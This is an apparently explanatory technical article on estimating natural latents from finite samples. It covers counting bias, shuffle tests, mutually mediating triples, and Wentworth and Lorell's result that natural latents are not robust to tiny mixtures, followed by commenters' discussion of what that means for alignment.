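The maximal correlation between independent observables is zero, but in a finite sample it is generally positive. For two independent ten-valued observables, it is typically about 5.3/√N with N samples, or 0.17 with 1000. If β is less than this, the search will replace the constant latent with one that describes a pattern found only in the sample. With equal weights (β = 0.5), this typically happens only below about 110 samples. With β = 0.1, which weights mediation nine times as heavily as redundancy,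 preventing it takes about 2800 samples.

Restricting the encoder also helps. With five possible answers per question, a full encoder table for the 50-question survey would need 5⁵⁰ (about 10³⁵) rows. CorEx builds its encoder from a separate table for each question, so a binary latent needs only about 250 numbers. *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017) recommends CorEx for finding the strongest dependencies in small samples and reports that a linear version beat leading methods at estimating covariances from limited stock-market data.

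### What held-out data can check

The standard protection against overfitting is to freeze the encoder and measure its errors on held-out samples. This exposes an encoder that has memorized a list of its training samples, because the new samples aren't on the list. The counting bias remains, because it also affects errors measured on the new samples.

Randomly shuffling the values of Y among held-out samples with the same value of Λ can measure that bias. The shuffle makes X and Y independent given Λ but keeps everything else about the tables the same, so any remaining mediation error is due to chance. In the example with 1000 samples, the shuffled estimates would average about 0.12 bits with a standard deviation of 0.013, so a true error of 0.1 bits would stand out clearly but one of 0.01 bits would not.

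Counting doesn't work for images or long texts, because no value ever repeats. Instead, we can train one network to predict Y from Λ and another to predict Y from Λ and X together. If the second network is reliably better on held-out data, Λ doesn't fully mediate. If it is no better, either Λ mediates or the network failed to find the dependence, so the test can't confirm mediation. For example, if Y is an encrypted copy of X and the key is fixed, the two can share all their information even though no practical predictor can detect the relationship. The same test works for redundancy, with Λ as the variable to predict, and has the same limitation.

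Researchers might be able to avoid sampling by examining the model itself. In the discussion of *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, someone asked whether researchers would check the conditions on a model like Llama by running statistical tests on data or by analyzing the model's mechanism. The reply was that this is a big open question.

### Looking for three variables that mediate each other

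Wentworth and Lorell suggested an approach that takes less computation, which is to search for three recorded variables that each mediate between the other two. This search needs no encoder, and because the stochastic errors are symmetric in X, Y and Λ, any of the three variables can serve as the latent. After finding such a triple, they planned to compute the deterministic constraint that links its members.

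The third variable can be an almost ideal latent for the other two even if it records the hidden variable imperfectly. Suppose three columns are independent readings of a hidden fair bit, each wrong 5.8% of the time. Any two of them disagree about 11% of the time, as in the earlier binary example, where the lowest possible total error was 0.275 bits. Using the third column as the latent gives a total error of 0.276 bits, which is lower than the 0.358 bits from using the hidden bit itself.

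A table with 100 columns has 161,700 triples, which a computer can check quickly, but the 4170 columns of the DNA data have about 12 billion. Many triples also pass for uninteresting reasons. Three unrelated columns mediate each other perfectly, and so do three copies of the same column, so the search should require the columns to share information without being duplicates. Counting bias adds only about 0.001 bits to each error for binary columns with 1000 samples, which is negligible, but it still adds 0.06 bits for three ten-valued columns with 10,000 samples.

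### Dependence too rare to appear in the data

A sample can't show that an event has zero probability. In one example from *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"*, Y is a copy of a fair bit X, except that 1% of the time Y is a fresh random bit instead. X and Y differ in 0.5% of pairs on average, so a sample of 138 pairs has an even chance of containing no mismatch. If it contains none, X looks like an exact natural latent.

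Here the mistake is small, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a much worse case. Two observables, X1 and X2, are strings of a million bits. Under one distribution, X1 is random and a perfect channel copies it to X2. Under the other, the channel is broken and the strings are independent. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

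For Alice, X1 is an excellent latent. It mediates exactly, and its only error comes from the chance that X2 fails to reveal it, which contributes about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. For Bob, the constant latent has no redundancy error and the same tiny mediation error. The KL divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence can turn one agent's beliefs into the other's. But Alice's latent carries a million bits about the observables, while Bob's carries none. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove that agents with nearly the same distribution must have nearly the same natural latents. This example rules out any such bound in terms of KL divergence.

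A single sample would almost always be enough to tell whose channel is the real one. But no realistic number of samples could settle whether the unlikely alternative should have a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ or zero, because even a billion samples would have less than a one in a million chance of including it. If Alice gave the broken channel zero probability, the divergence of Bob's distribution from hers would be infinite instead of 50 bits, although her data would look the same. So the divergence between two agents' distributions can depend almost entirely on beliefs that neither agent has tested.

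A measured error can also be too low because rare events are missing from the sample. An event with probability 3/N has about a 5% chance of not appearing in N samples. If the observables share k bits whenever the event happens, it can add at most about 3k/N bits to the true mediation error of a constant latent. This is about 0.01 bits for ten-valued observables and 1000 samples, but 3 bits for million-bit observables and a million samples.

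Wentworth and Lorell considered several remedies. One is to assume that a single true distribution exists and that both agents look for latents that are approximately natural over it, as far as they can tell from their limited observations. Another is to use only latents built by resampling the observables. In the example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observables. In July 2024 they added a bound of this kind that holds for any two distributions. They called it mediocre because it grows with the number of observables.

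Several commenters doubted that the sensitivity was a problem. One imagined a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between two rival theories of neural activity. The paper would contain few bits compared with the complexity of a brain, but it could rightly change which concepts researchers use. Another commenter expected abrupt changes at phase transitions but would be more comfortable if they were rare. A third said that alignment needs a way to pin down which concept someone means, and that the example showed one hoped-for way of doing this failing. The reply was that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, and that two AI systems trained on slightly different data, or an AI and a human, probably don't differ in this way.

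Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent and probability for each hypothesis, instead of deriving one latent from the mixture. The example has a latent Λ that does this. It equals the shared string when X1 and X2 match and is blank otherwise. It mediates almost perfectly for both agents, and either observable leaves only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of uncertainty about it. Its total error is almost 10,000 times smaller than that of Alice's or Bob's original latent, and both agents can use the same encoder. A search using either agent's full distribution would therefore select this latent over the original ones. But samples from the broken channel would never contain a match, so a search using only those samples could not distinguish this latent from a constant.
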